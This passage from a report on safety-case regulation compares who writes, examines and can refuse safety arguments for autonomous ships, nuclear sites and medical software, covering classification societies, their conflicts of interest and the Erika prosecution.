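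The review by Preston and colleagues describes three shipping projects from York's earlier programme. One studied the limits within which an autonomous ship can safely depart from its planned route. Another developed ways to detect faults in unmanned vessels. The third, at Swansea University, examined the law, including the legal position of people working in shore control centres. This also affects safety, because operators who are unsure of their authority over a ship may hesitate. The projects could help anyone writing a safety case, but there is no published evidence that a regulator changed a rule because of them. York also trains staff of Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, so it may have influenced how officials read safety cases.

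### Classification societies

Classification societies such as Norway's DNV and Britain's Lloyd's Register do much of the detailed checking. They write technical rules for ships, examine designs and inspect ships in service. A ship that satisfies the rules is "in class", which insurers and ports generally expect. Many flag states also authorise these private organisations to carry out legally required inspections and issue certificates on the state's behalf.

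Classification societies have moved faster than the IMO. Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned vessels in 2017, and DNV now has class rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships. DNV's rules treat functions such as navigation and engine control separately and distinguish control on board from control ashore. A designer can therefore argue for remote engine control without having to show that the ship can navigate itself.

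Shipowners choose and pay the classification society that certifies their ship. A strict society may lose customers to a lenient one, and a society that helped to develop an autonomous system may later have to judge it. Governments and the societies' own association set minimum standards to limit these problems. Courts can also punish a society. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off France in 1999 and polluted the coast, French courts convicted the Italian society RINA, which had certified the ship. Such a conviction is a deterrent, but it comes years later and does not help a port official decide whether to let an autonomous ship enter.

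Lloyd's Register is also connected to York through its owner, a charity that is the main funder of York's centre. A shipowner who wanted an assessor without that connection could choose DNV, and a flag state could ask for a second opinion.

### Who can refuse a weak safety case

| Sector | Who writes the argument | Who examines it | Who can refuse it | What academic work has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
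| Healthcare in England | The manufacturer and the hospital | Their own clinical safety officers; an approved body for higher-risk devices | The hospital; the approved body where one is involved; the MHRA after sale | Helped to write a voluntary standard |
| Nuclear sites | The site operator | ONR | ONR, before major changes | Gave ONR methods to practise with; rules unchanged |
| Shipping | The designer or owner | A classification society, often on behalf of the flag state | The society and the flag state | Research and training; no documented rule change |

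ONR has the strongest position because it employs its own assessors and operators cannot choose another regulator. Its difficulty is technical, since Adelard found that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that a learned component is highly reliable. Until someone does, ONR can refuse approval.

In shipping, the power to refuse an autonomous ship is divided among many countries and competing companies, and there is no compulsory international standard for autonomy. A flag state can refuse such a ship a certificate, but another may accept it. A foreign port can still inspect the ship and detain it if it finds the ship unsafe.

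Low-risk medical software depends most on the conscience and skill of its makers and buyers. The DCB0129 and DCB0160 standards are compulsory, but no outside body has to read the safety cases they require. That may be enough for a product like Dora, with a fixed decision rule and a trial supervised by specialists. Once a language model handles the conversation, NHS England could use its review of the standards to require an independent assessor, at least for systems that speak to patients without a clinician on the line.
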